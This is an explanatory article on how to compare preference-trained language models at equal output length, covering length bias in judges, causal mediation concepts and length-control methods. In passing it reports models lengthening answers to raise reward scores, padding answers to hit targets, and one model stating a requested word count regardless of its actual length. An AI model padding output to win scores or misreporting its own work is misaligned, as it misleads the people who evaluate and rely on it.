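# Comparing trained language models at equal output length

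## Why output length complicates comparing two trained models

Comparing language models at equal output length helps show whether training has improved a model's answers or mostly made them longer. Developers who train a model on people's preferences usually check the result by counting how often a judge prefers its answers to the older model's. But the new answers tend to be longer, and judges tend to pick longer answers.

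In *A Long Way to Go*, for example, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on WebGPT, a collection of open-ended questions with pairs of answers that people had ranked. After this training, the model's average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 (a token is a word or a piece of one). On 500 questions not used in training, a panel of language models imitating human raters preferred the newly trained model's answers 58% of the time.

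It is unclear what the 58% measures, because a count of wins treats an answer that is more accurate the same as one that is only longer. One WebGPT question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before training, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added a paragraph about glass, cups, salt and sand. Another question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The earlier answer was one sentence about muscle memory. The later one added discomfort, safety concerns, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that it was mostly "a matter of choice and comfort". A judge who preferred the later answer both times would have had a good reason only on the magnet question. Even there, the improvement is in the first few words, and the rest of the paragraph could be cut without much loss.

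### How preference training works

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers therefore call a trained model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, and training changes these probabilities.

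The supervised baseline is usually made by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on example answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained theirs on Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posters had written. This kind of training pushes the model to copy bad examples as well as good ones, and it does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym.

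Each item of preference data holds a prompt, two answers and a mark for the better one. The marks often come from paid labellers, as in WebGPT, one of three collections that Singhal and colleagues used. The second collection used upvotes on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. In the third, RLCD, a model wrote both answers, one of them under instructions designed to make it worse. The longer answer was preferred in more than half of the pairs in all three collections, with 55.7% for WebGPT and 63.1% for RLCD.

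Developers then train a reward model on these pairs. It reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $R(x,y)$. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)}+e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

The chance that a person prefers one answer over the other depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected as reliably as possible.

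Next comes reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) raises the probability of answers that score well. What the algorithm maximises is the score minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the supervised baseline, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the baseline. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are somewhat reliable.

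Neither formula refers to length, but if longer answers get higher scores, a model can easily raise its score by writing more. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found that longer answers did score higher when they ran 4,000 answers from a supervised baseline through an ordinary reward model. Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy directly from the preference pairs, and in experiments by Singhal and colleagues it still lengthened the WebGPT answers from 100 tokens to 164.

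### The judge and the win rate

To find out whether training helped, an evaluator gives both policies the same prompts and asks a judge, either a person or another language model, which answer is better. A policy's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer. A policy compared with itself gets 50%. If one policy wins 290 of 500 prompts and the other wins 210, their win rates are 58% and 42%.

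A win rate depends on the opponent, the prompts and the judge. Stiennon and colleagues had people compare each policy's summaries with the ones the Reddit posters had written. In AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic test, a version of GPT-4 compares each policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of one fixed model. The judge returns a probability for each pair instead of a plain verdict, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

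Output length can change the result of a comparison a great deal. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only the prompt given to the fixed baseline model, whose win rate is 50% by construction, without retraining it. The model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and 64.3% when told to answer in as much detail as possible. A defect in the judge may not explain the whole difference, since a more detailed answer may well be a better one.

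### Three ways for length and preference to go together

A judge sometimes prefers the longer of two answers that are equally correct and equally informative. Testing for this bias requires changing an answer's length without changing its content. School mathematics suits such a test because a correct solution can be made much longer and remain correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models this way, using a language model to lengthen correct solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions, to an average of 477 words. A reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, scored the longer solutions higher. State-of-the-art reward models could make the opposite error and score them lower. An evaluator therefore has to check even the direction of the effect for the judge in use.

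Human judges also prefer longer answers, though less strongly than language-model judges do. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of models that hold spoken conversations, reports a preference for longer responses of 12.9% among human judges and 17.3% among model judges. Part of the human preference may be justified, if the longer responses contained more information. The additional preference among model judges is harder to justify, at least for anyone who uses them as a cheap substitute for people.

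People also tend to prefer longer answers because they contain more useful information. This is clearest in summaries, where writers must trade conciseness against coverage, meaning how much of the important information they include, and the right balance depends on what the reader wants. The trained policies of Stiennon and colleagues wrote longer summaries than the baselines. Labellers rated these summaries higher on every quality they assessed, especially coverage, so readers who wanted coverage were right to prefer them.

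In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of an answer's length from that of its content. GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. They pasted three copies of an answer together, which tripled its length without adding information. The tripled answer lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. When they asked for comprehensive answers, these beat ordinary ones, which beat brief ones. This is decent evidence that length alone did not determine the judge's preferences.

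The result from Hu and colleagues is weaker evidence that the judge rewarded *useful* words. They measured information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt, and a confident falsehood can be as unpredictable as a fact. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges comparing answers about images were right more than 65% of the time on a set of pairs in which the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases. When the experimenters raised that share to half, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Judges can apparently favor a more informative answer even when it is wrong, and an evaluator who counts every extra fact as a sign of quality will make the same mistake.

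The last possibility is that some prompts call for both a long answer and a particular skill. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of a reasoning question in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a post about a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two anonymous models. A model that works through the steps of such a question writes more and is also more likely to get the answer right. Dubois and colleagues make the related point that models perform unevenly across instructions, so one may be far better at coding than at anything else.

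An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose that half of 100 prompts ask for a computer program and half are small talk, and that the new policy has learned a lot about programming. On the programming prompts, its answers are longer than the old policy's, and it wins 40 of 50 because its programs run. On small talk, the two policies' answers are equally long, and it wins 25 of 50. Its overall win rate is 65%, and it wins more often where its answers are longer. But suppose also that its longest programs win no more often than its shortest. Then the extra length didn't contribute to the wins, and the two occurred together because the new policy writes both longer and better answers to programming prompts.

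The pattern can reverse with different prompts. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model to score harmlessness instead of helpfulness, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. Training on this reward model did not lengthen the answers. Refusals are short, and a refusal is often the right answer to a harmful request.

Wins that come from the judge's preference for length are judging errors, and a good comparison should remove them. But if longer outputs win because their content is useful, the training has done what it was meant to do, and removing those wins makes the better policy look worse than it is. When the type of prompt affects both output length and wins, it makes sense to adjust for prompt type, because adjusting for length alone risks mistaking a real skill for wordiness. Most real comparisons probably include some of each, in proportions that can't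 be determined from the win rate.

### Counting length

Comparing models at equal output length requires choosing a unit of length. Tokens are the natural unit for people who train models, but different models split text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph may be 100 tokens for one model and 115 for another. When the models come from different families, counting both outputs with the same tokenizer avoids this problem, as does counting words or characters, which do not depend on the model.

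Anyone comparing output lengths also has to decide which text counts. Many current models write out long reasoning before the answer the user reads. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, counts only the characters in the final answer. The scores it reports on HealthBench Hard, a test that grades answers to health questions, imply an average of about 4,100 characters for KMed-31B and 1,700 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Competing models evidently still differ widely in output length, as they did in 2023.

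Then there is the choice between differences and ratios, which can disagree about something as basic as which policy grew more. These are the average lengths that Singhal and colleagues measured before and after reinforcement learning on each of their three collections, with the differences and ratios worked out from them:

| Training data | Tokens before | Tokens after | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
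| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 130 | 2.30 |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 54 | 1.27 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 35 | 1.59 |

By difference, training on Stack Exchange lengthened answers more than training on RLCD did. By ratio it was the other way round.

Which measure is better depends on why length matters. The absolute difference suits concerns about reading time, because 54 extra tokens take the same time to read whatever the answer's starting length. If the concern is how a longer answer impresses a judge, the proportional difference seems more suitable. Li and colleagues point out that answers of 500 and 520 tokens are roughly equal in length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are very different, though both gaps are 20 tokens. They therefore divide the difference by the sum of the two lengths, which gives about 0.02 for the long pair and 0.33 for the short one. The result can never exceed 1, so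 a single enormous answer cannot outweigh all the others.

Two policies can have the same average output length even if their answers to each prompt differ in length. For example, if one policy always writes 150 tokens and another alternates between 50 and 250, both average 150 tokens, but every pair of answers differs by 100. "Equal length" can refer to the two answers a judge compares or to the two policies' average outputs, and a claim about one may not hold for the other.

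### Four ways of holding length equal

The most direct approach is to make the answers equal in length before the judge sees them, either by cutting the long ones or by having the policies generate new ones at a set length. An evaluator can also leave the answers unchanged, sort them into narrow length ranges, called buckets, and compare only answers in the same bucket. A third option is to fit a regression to all the judged pairs, estimate how much the length difference shifts the judge's choice, and predict the win rate with no length difference. Finally, an evaluator can plot each policy's quality against its output length and look for policies that do better without writing more. Readers can then decide how much extra length a given gain in quality is worth.

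## What "better at equal length" can mean

Truncating answers, grouping them by length, fitting a regression and plotting quality against length can produce different numbers for the same two policies, even with unlimited data, because the methods estimate different quantities. An evaluator has to work out which quantity matters for the decision before asking whether a given method can estimate it.

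### An example with two kinds of prompt

Suppose half of the prompts are lookups, such as the boiling point of ethanol, and half are how-to questions, such as how to bleed a radiator. Policy A writes 100 tokens on every prompt. Policy B writes 100 tokens on lookups and 300 on how-to questions. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 1. The table below gives invented scores for each policy at each length, including lengths the policy would write only if forced to.

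| Prompts | A at 100 tokens | A at 300 tokens | B at 100 tokens | B at 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| How-to questions | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Both policies score lower on lookups at 300 tokens, because a question about a boiling point doesn't need a two-paragraph answer. Both score higher on how-to questions at 300 tokens, which leaves room for the steps, and B uses that room better than A. If the evaluator lets the policies choose their own lengths, half of these scores never occur, because A never writes 300 tokens and B never writes 300 on a lookup or 100 on a how-to question.

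### Four quantities

Let $L_x(p)$ be the length of policy $p$'s answer to prompt $x$ when nobody interferes, and let $S_x(p,\ell)$ be the score that the answer would get if it were $\ell$ tokens long. $E$ stands for the average over all prompts. The total difference compares the policies as they are:

$$T = E\big[S_x(B, L_x(B)) - S_x(A, L_x(A))\big]$$

In the example, B averages 0.85 (0.9 on one half of the prompts and 0.8 on the other) and A averages 0.70, so the total gain is 0.15. A developer who is about to replace A with B and show users whatever B writes needs this number. It includes everything B gains by writing more, but it doesn't account for users' reading time unless the judge does.

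The controlled direct effect is the difference that would remain if both policies had to write the same fixed number of tokens on every prompt:

$$D(\ell) = E\big[S_x(B,\ell) - S_x(A,\ell)\big]$$

The term "controlled direct effect" comes from epidemiology. *Mediation Analysis* (VanderWeele, 2016) defines it as the effect of an exposure on an outcome when an intervention fixes an intermediate variable at a chosen value. Here the exposure is the choice of policy, the intermediate variable is length and the outcome is the score.

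At 100 tokens both policies average 0.70, so $D(100)$ is 0, and a company that has to fit every answer into a small box on a phone screen gains nothing from using B. At 300 tokens B averages 0.80 and A averages 0.75, so $D(300)$ is 0.05. This figure applies to a company that wants a 300-token entry on every topic in its help pages. B's advantage depends on the length chosen, so there is no single gain at equal length.

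*A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* gives a medical example of the same form, the effect that hormone therapy would have on breast cancer risk if every woman had a screening mammogram. That effect is useful to someone who can persuade women to have mammograms, just as $D(100)$ is useful to someone who can and will hold answers to 100 tokens.

The average difference inside length buckets involves no intervention. The evaluator takes the answers as the policies wrote them, sorts them by length, subtracts A's mean score from B's in each bucket and averages the results:

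$$K = \sum_k w_k\,\big(\bar S_{B,k} - \bar S_{A,k}\big)$$

Here $\bar S_{B,k}$ is the mean score of B's answers in bucket $k$, and $w_k$ is that bucket's share of the answers, counting only buckets with answers from both policies. In the example, only the 100-token bucket has answers from both. B's mean there is 0.90 and A's is 0.70, so $K$ is 0.20.

This is more than B's total gain, although B is no better than A at 100 tokens on either kind of prompt. Half of A's answers in the bucket are to how-to questions, which are hard to answer in 100 tokens, whereas all of B's are to lookups. Someone who knew which policy wrote a 100-token answer, but not the prompt, could use the bucket means to guess its score. But the 0.20 would mislead a developer choosing between the policies. Separating the two kinds of prompt within the bucket would give a difference of 0 on lookups and no comparison on how-to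 questions.

Computing $D(\ell)$ at every length gives a curve instead of a single number. In the example, $D$ is 0 at 100 tokens and 0.05 at 300. The curve is useful to a developer who hasn't chosen a length yet or who lets users set it. Plotting the two policies' scores separately is better, because the difference alone doesn't show whether either policy improves with length. In the example, A's average score rises from 0.70 to 0.75 and B's from 0.70 to 0.80.

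Even the full curve doesn't measure B's skill at choosing which questions to answer at length, because each point on the curve uses one fixed length for every question. B scores 0.80 when it has to write 300 tokens on every question, but 0.85 when it chooses the length.

The same definitions work for a judge who compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one, with the win rate minus 50% replacing the difference in scores.

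### Letting one policy set the lengths

An evaluator can also hold each answer to the length one of the two policies would have produced for that prompt. For AlpacaEval's length control, Dubois and colleagues ask what the win rate would be if the evaluated model's outputs were as long as the baseline's. They cite VanderWeele's work on controlled direct effects, but the baseline's length varies by prompt, so their question is arguably closer to what VanderWeele calls a natural direct effect. That effect fixes the intermediate variable for each individual at the value it would have had without the exposure. The two effects are equal if policy and length do not interact, meaning B's advantage is the same at every length.

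In the example they do interact, so it matters which policy sets the lengths. At A's lengths, B would write 100 tokens on everything and gain nothing. At B's lengths, A would write 300 tokens on how-to questions and average 0.80, which leaves B ahead by 0.05. From the second calculation, a developer can learn that A could have had 0.10 of B's total gain of 0.15 without retraining, just by writing longer answers to how-to questions.

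Some epidemiologists see little practical use in natural effects. *A further critique* argues that no health policy could make each woman follow the screening behavior she would have had without hormone therapy, partly because some of that behavior is unobserved. The objection is much weaker for language models because an evaluator can give both models the same prompt and count the tokens in each response, whereas a woman either takes the therapy or doesn't.

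### Length as a mediator

A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, makes it easier to see what each calculation removes. One path runs from the policy through the length of the answer to the verdict, since a policy can win by writing more. Another runs from the policy through the content of the answer to the verdict. The prompt has an arrow to length, because how-to questions get longer answers, and an arrow to the verdict, because some questions are harder to answer well.

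Length is a mediator because it lies between the policy and the verdict. A confounder has to influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. Age, for example, confounds a comparison between people who take a drug and people who don't if older people are more likely to take it and also more likely to die. Length isn't a confounder because the evaluator chooses the policy before the policy generates any text, so the length of an answer can't influence which policy produced it.

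Papers on evaluation often call length a confounder anyway. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AlpacaEval's regression as removing length as "a confounding factor", and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) warns that length can confound preference-based evaluation. Dubois and colleagues use both words. Li and colleagues include length among the confounders in their leaderboard regression, but add that the definition of a confounder is partly open to interpretation.

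Treating length as a confounder makes sense if the cause of interest is an answer's content rather than the policy that wrote it. A habit of writing at length then affects both the content and the length, and a judge who likes long text will overrate the content. But leaderboards report the adjusted scores as scores for models, and when the model is the cause, length is a mediator.

Adjusting for a confounder brings an estimate closer to the true effect of switching policies, while adjusting for a mediator removes part of that effect. In an ordinary evaluation, both policies answer the same prompts, so the plain difference of 0.15 already measures the effect as the judge sees it and needs no correction. An evaluator may have good reason to adjust for a mediator, for instance if the judge rewards padding, but the result then applies to a hypothetical world in which the policies write at some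 other length.

It is also hard to say exactly which part of length's effect a comparison at equal length removes. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe features like length as mediators of multiple mechanisms. Fuller coverage, step-by-step reasoning and the judge's preference for long text can all act through length, so fixing the length restricts them together. Whether the evaluator should want to remove them all depends on how much of the effect of length reflects real quality.

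### Common causes of length and verdict

An evaluator can measure a controlled direct effect by making both policies write at the chosen length. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* notes that such effects can, in principle, be studied experimentally. Many evaluators, however, don't control the length of the answers they compare, so they need assumptions to infer the results they didn't observe.

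VanderWeele lists two requirements for estimating the controlled direct effect. The analyst must account for anything that influences both the exposure and the outcome, and for anything that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Giving both policies the same prompts meets the first requirement. It doesn't meet the second, because the evaluator assigns the policies but not the lengths, so other factors can still influence both length and verdict.

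VanderWeele shows that this can go wrong even in a randomized trial. Patients who received cognitive behavioral therapy had fewer symptoms of depression three months later. They were also more likely to be taking antidepressants, so the therapy might have worked only by getting people to take antidepressants. A regression of symptoms on therapy and antidepressant use appeared to show that antidepressants made depression worse, and that the direct effect of therapy was larger than its total effect. This was probably because the people taking antidepressants were in harder circumstances, such as having lost someone close to them, that the regression did not include.

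The lookup and how-to example goes wrong in the same way. Suppose an evaluator fits a linear regression of the score on the policy and the number of tokens, using only the answers the policies naturally write. The best fit gives B a 0.20 advantage and subtracts 0.05 for every 100 tokens. Again the direct effect is larger than the total effect, and length, the mediator, looks harmful, although longer answers are much better on how-to questions. B's long answers score lower than its short ones only because they answer harder questions.

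Holding length fixed creates this problem. A and B face the same mixture of prompts over the whole evaluation, but not among 100-token answers, because B gives answers of that length only to lookups. *A Resampling Approach for Causal Inference on Novel Two-Point Time-Series* describes the same problem in a medical setting. Sorting people by whether they have diabetes blocks the path from a treatment through diabetes to heart disease, but it opens new paths through age and gender, which affect both diseases. The remedy is to adjust for age and gender too. An evaluator can likewise adjust for prompt type if someone has recorded it.

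Other common causes are harder to record. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that step-by-step reasoning may be a common cause they missed. They say they want to run randomized trials of the effect of length. Reasoning is also awkward because the policy itself determines whether it happens. VanderWeele notes that when the exposure affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, analysts can still estimate a controlled direct effect, but they need special methods rather than ordinary regression.

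If a common cause may be missing, the evaluator can at least ask how much difference it could make. VanderWeele gives a formula for yes-or-no outcomes, so take the scores in the example as the chance that the judge finds an answer acceptable. Let $\gamma$ be the largest factor by which the missing variable could raise that chance for B's answers at a given length. Let $\lambda$ be the largest factor by which any value of the variable is more common among B's answers than among A's answers of the same length. The missing variable can then have inflated the ratio of B's success rate to A's by at most

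$$F = \frac{\gamma\lambda}{\gamma+\lambda-1}$$

In the 100-token bucket, that ratio is 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.29. Suppose nobody recorded the prompt type. At 100 tokens, B does 1.8 times as well on lookups as on how-to questions (0.9 against 0.5), and lookups are twice as common among B's answers as among A's. So $F$ is 3.6 divided by 2.8, also about 1.29, and dividing the observed ratio by $F$ gives exactly 1. Prompt type could therefore account for the entire difference in the bucket, as it does in this example.

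A real evaluator would not know $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ and would have to try a range of values. The formula also assumes that the policy does not influence the missing variable, which is true of prompt type but not of a habit of reasoning step by step.

### Overlap and interaction

Recording the prompt type is not enough if the two policies never write at the same length on the same type of prompt. *Types of path-specific causal mediation effects* states the condition formally. In the notation used here, with $c$ for the type of prompt, it is

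$$P(L=\ell \mid p, c) > 0$$

for both policies and every type of prompt. That is, each policy must have some chance of writing $\ell$ tokens on each type. This is the overlap condition, and the example fails it at both lengths. B never answers a how-to question in 100 tokens, and A never writes 300 tokens on anything.

Regression software does not warn about this. If the evaluator adds prompt type to the straight-line regression, the fit is perfect, with an advantage of 0 for B and a gain of 0.15 per 100 tokens. That advantage is correct at 100 tokens but wrong at 300, where B is 0.05 ahead. The regression predicts that A would score 0.8 on how-to questions at 300 tokens, when it would actually score 0.7. For lookups at 300 tokens, it predicts a score of 1.2, although the maximum is 1.

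The mistake was to assume that extra length helps both policies, and both kinds of prompt, by the same amount. In the example, an extra 200 tokens on a how-to question raises B's score by 0.3 and A's by 0.2, while on a lookup it lowers either score by 0.1. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that when exposure and mediator interact, the controlled direct effect varies with the level of the mediator. A regression without an interaction term can only give one estimate of that effect for all levels.

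VanderWeele's version of the regression has such a term, a coefficient on the exposure multiplied by the mediator, which lets length matter more for one policy than for the other. But estimating it requires answers from each policy at more than one length, and A always writes 100 tokens. The perfect fit doesn't support the regression either, because the natural answers supply four averages and the regression has four coefficients, so it would have fitted any four numbers.

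An evaluator who would rather not make these assumptions can report a range. *Controlled direct and mediated effects* (VanderWeele, 2011) derives bounds on the controlled direct effect when unmeasured common causes remain. In the example, the crudest bounds come from letting each unseen score be anything from 0 to 1, which puts $D(100)$ between −0.25 and 0.25 and $D(300)$ between −0.6 and 0.9.

Extra assumptions narrow the range. If the evaluator assumes that B's how-to answers would be no better at 100 tokens than at 300, the upper limit for $D(100)$ falls to 0.15, but the range is still too wide to use for choosing a policy. Getting the policies to write at the missing lengths would narrow it far more.

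## Making the answers equal in length before judging

The most direct way to learn how a policy would score at another length is to get an answer of that length from it. An evaluator can get a 100-token answer by cutting a longer one or by asking for a short one, and the two may deserve very different scores. $S_x(p,\ell)$, the score an answer would get if it were $\ell$ tokens long, could mean the score of the cut answer or of the one written short.

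### Two ways to shorten an answer

Suppose someone asks, "Roots are growing out of my basil's pot. Should I repot it now, in October, or wait until spring?" The policy writes 42 words:

Repotting a plant in autumn usually sets it back because it grows slowly in low light, so it's better to repot most houseplants in spring. But roots growing out of the pot mean your basil has run out of room, so it's worth repotting now.

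If the evaluator cuts this answer after 22 words, it ends with "Most houseplants should wait until spring." A reader would leave the basil in its pot, which is the opposite of what the full answer recommends.

Suppose the evaluator instead adds "Answer in 22 words" to the question, and the same policy writes:

> Repot it now. Autumn repotting slows most plants, but roots outside the pot mean that your basil has run out of room.

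This answer is also 22 words long, but its advice is right. The prompt included the limit from the start, so the policy could put the conclusion first and drop the point about light.

The policy might also ignore the request and write the original 42 words. The evaluator could count that as a loss, which penalizes disobedience even though the advice is good. Cutting the answer would again produce the wrong advice, and accepting it at full length would leave the answers unequal in length.

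To separate the two quantities, let $y_p(x)$ be policy $p$'s ordinary answer to prompt $x$, and $y_p(x)_{\le\ell}$ its first $\ell$ tokens. Let $y_p(x,\ell)$ be the answer when the prompt also asks for $\ell$ tokens, and let $s$ be the judge's score. Then

$$D_{\text{cut}}(\ell) = E\big[s(y_B(x)_{\le\ell}) - s(y_A(x)_{\le\ell})\big]$$

$$D_{\text{ask}}(\ell) = E\big[s(y_B(x,\ell)) - s(y_A(x,\ell))\big]$$

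$D_{\text{cut}}$ and $D_{\text{ask}}$ are controlled direct effects of different interventions. A company whose app clips the text it receives needs $D_{\text{cut}}$, or $D_{\text{ask}}$ if it can put the length limit in the prompt.

### Cutting and capping

The evaluator can cut both policies' answers at the same token count, say 100. Answers shorter than the cutoff stay as they are, so the lengths end up equal only if nearly every original answer is longer than the cutoff, but a lower cutoff also removes more text.

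This method estimates $D_{\text{cut}}$, and it favors policies that state their conclusions first. A policy that reasons first can lose its conclusion, which is the part the reader needed, even if the reasoning is what made the conclusion right.

An evaluator can keep more text by cutting only the longer answer in each pair, at the end of the sentence nearest to the shorter answer's length. The judge then compares a complete answer with a fragment. In the example of lookups and how-to questions, policy A's 100-token answer on bleeding a radiator is complete but thin. Policy B's 300-token answer, cut to 100 tokens, may end before the step of opening the valve. B would probably score less than the 0.5 it would get by writing a 100-token answer, so A would score higher even though $D_{\text{ask}}(100)$ is 0.

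When an evaluator cuts B's answers to the lengths of A's, the comparison estimates B's advantage at those lengths minus the damage from cutting. It can still be useful as a one-sided test. If B wins even without its endings, the removed text can't explain the win, but the evaluator learns little from a loss because the cutting may have caused it.

Capping generation means stopping a policy when it reaches a set number of tokens. If the prompt doesn't mention the cap, the capped answer is identical to the start of the uncapped one, given the same random draws. Capping at evaluation time therefore estimates the same $D_{\text{cut}}$ as cutting finished answers, but uses less computation.

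If a length cap applies during training, the policy can learn to finish within it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained policies to summarize novels by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries. They capped passage summaries at 128 tokens, the next level at 192 and higher levels at 384, and cut anything longer before labelers saw it. The policies were trained on the labelers' choices. A summary missing its ending would tend to lose, so training would favor policies that finished within the limit. In practice, the summaries did not often reach the limit.

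### Asking for a stated length

Adding a length request to the prompt comes closest to $D_{\text{ask}}$ if both policies comply. When they don't, the result also depends on how well each follows length instructions.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) introduced a version of AlpacaEval that adds a word limit to each of 802 prompts. For each prompt, three strong models first wrote answers without a limit. The shortest answer's word count became the limit, and the tested model's answer was compared against that shortest answer. A tested model that exceeded the limit lost automatically. Otherwise, a judge compared the two answers without being told the limit.

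The last column below divides each model's win rate by the share of its answers that stayed within the limit.

| Model | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 58.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

Llama 3 70B has the highest win rate of the four, but the lowest when automatic losses are excluded. It seems to have come first because it kept to the limit more often, not because its answers were better. The last column doesn't cleanly measure content either, because each model's figure covers a different set of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit most often when the limit was above 200 words, so its remaining prompts skew toward short answers.

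Users who set a word limit presumably want models to respect it, so the automatic losses are fair from their point of view. But the losses are a problem for a developer who wants to know whether preference training improved the content of the answers, because training may also have changed how well the policy follows length requests, and the win rate would combine both changes.

### How closely models obey

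Models usually don't write to an exact length when asked. In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models for texts of 16 to 8,192 words. They gave an exact match a score of 100 and lowered the score as the relative error grew, faster for texts that were too short. A score of 60 corresponds to writing about 26% too much or 10% too little, and 23 of the models averaged below 60. GPT-4o missed the requested length by 31% on average, and o3-mini, the best model, by 13%. The longest requests account for much of the failure, but eight models scored below 60 even when asked for 128 words or fewer.

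Models follow upper limits on length much better than exact word counts. GPT-4o scored 97 when Zhang and colleagues asked for at most a given number of words, and 49 when they asked for an exact number. But an upper limit doesn't make two answers equal in length, since one policy may write 290 words under a 300-word limit and the other 40.

One difficulty is that models count words badly. When Zhang and colleagues had models append a word count to their own text, the counts were often wrong, and GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number regardless of how many words it had written.

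The errors are also large at the lengths typical of chat answers. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, asked three small open models to summarize government reports in 100 to 400 words. Qwen3-4B missed by 71 words on average, Qwen3-8B by 61 and Llama-3.1-8B by 33. The unit also matters. Llama missed by 109 tokens when the request was in tokens, so an evaluator with a token target may get closer to it by asking for words and converting. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) warns, on thinner evidence, that GPT-5 follows limits in characters or sentences less reliably than limits in words.

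*BeLLMan* (2025) reports a test in which models summarized 100 research papers at requested lengths of 100 to 1,000 words. Larger models generally came closer to the target than smaller ones in the same family, and GPT-4o came closest overall. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But developers often compare training methods on small models, which miss the requested length by the most.

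An average error also doesn't show whether answers were too long or too short. If both policies miss a 200-word target by 60 words, their answers may be equally long or 120 words apart. An evaluator who asks for a length should therefore report the actual answer lengths for each policy separately.

Having a model count down the words as it writes makes the length more exact, at some risk to the content. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) told models to print a countdown number before every word, then removed the numbers. On free-form texts of up to 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 94.2% of the time, compared with 1.9% for a plain request.

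On MT-Bench, a set of varied chat questions, the countdown lowered GPT-4.1's score from an automatic judge by almost a full point, although the paper's abstract claims that the countdown preserves quality. The model's score rose from 4.06 to 5.33 when it wrote a free draft and then revised it with the countdown. Counting while composing seems to make the writing worse, so a comparison that uses a countdown partly measures how well each policy writes while counting.

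Xiao and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence to insert the running word count. This cut Qwen3-8B's average length error on the reports from 61 words to 21 and left the judged quality almost unchanged. On general questions, however, the models sometimes made their answers worse to reach the target length. An evaluator who forces a model that usually writes briefly to write 300 words may be judging padding it would not otherwise have written.

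### Keeping only answers of similar length

An evaluator can match lengths by selecting from the models' answers, without shortening them or adding a length instruction to the prompts. For example, the evaluator can draw 20 answers from each policy to every prompt, then pair answers from the two policies only if their lengths are within 10% of each other. The result is an average difference between answers of similar length to the same prompt, over the prompts where such pairs exist.

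Selecting only pairs of answers with similar lengths changes which prompts are included in the comparison. If model A's answers to a prompt about radiators run from 80 to 120 tokens and model B's from 220 to 380, no pair qualifies and the prompt drops out. The remaining prompts are those where the models already wrote similar amounts, which may be those where training changed the models least.

Selecting answers to match in length also changes which answers represent a policy. Policy B's shortest answer out of 20 may be short because B refused or skipped its usual reasoning. Sampling more answers produces more matching pairs, but the added pairs are increasingly unusual. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the scores of the selected answers with those of the policy's ordinary answers to the same prompts.

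When one side of the comparison is a fixed set of human texts, an evaluator can filter those texts by length and ask the models to match it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Blind to the Human Touch* to study whether language-model judges prefer summaries by other models to summaries by people. They kept only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the models for about 100.

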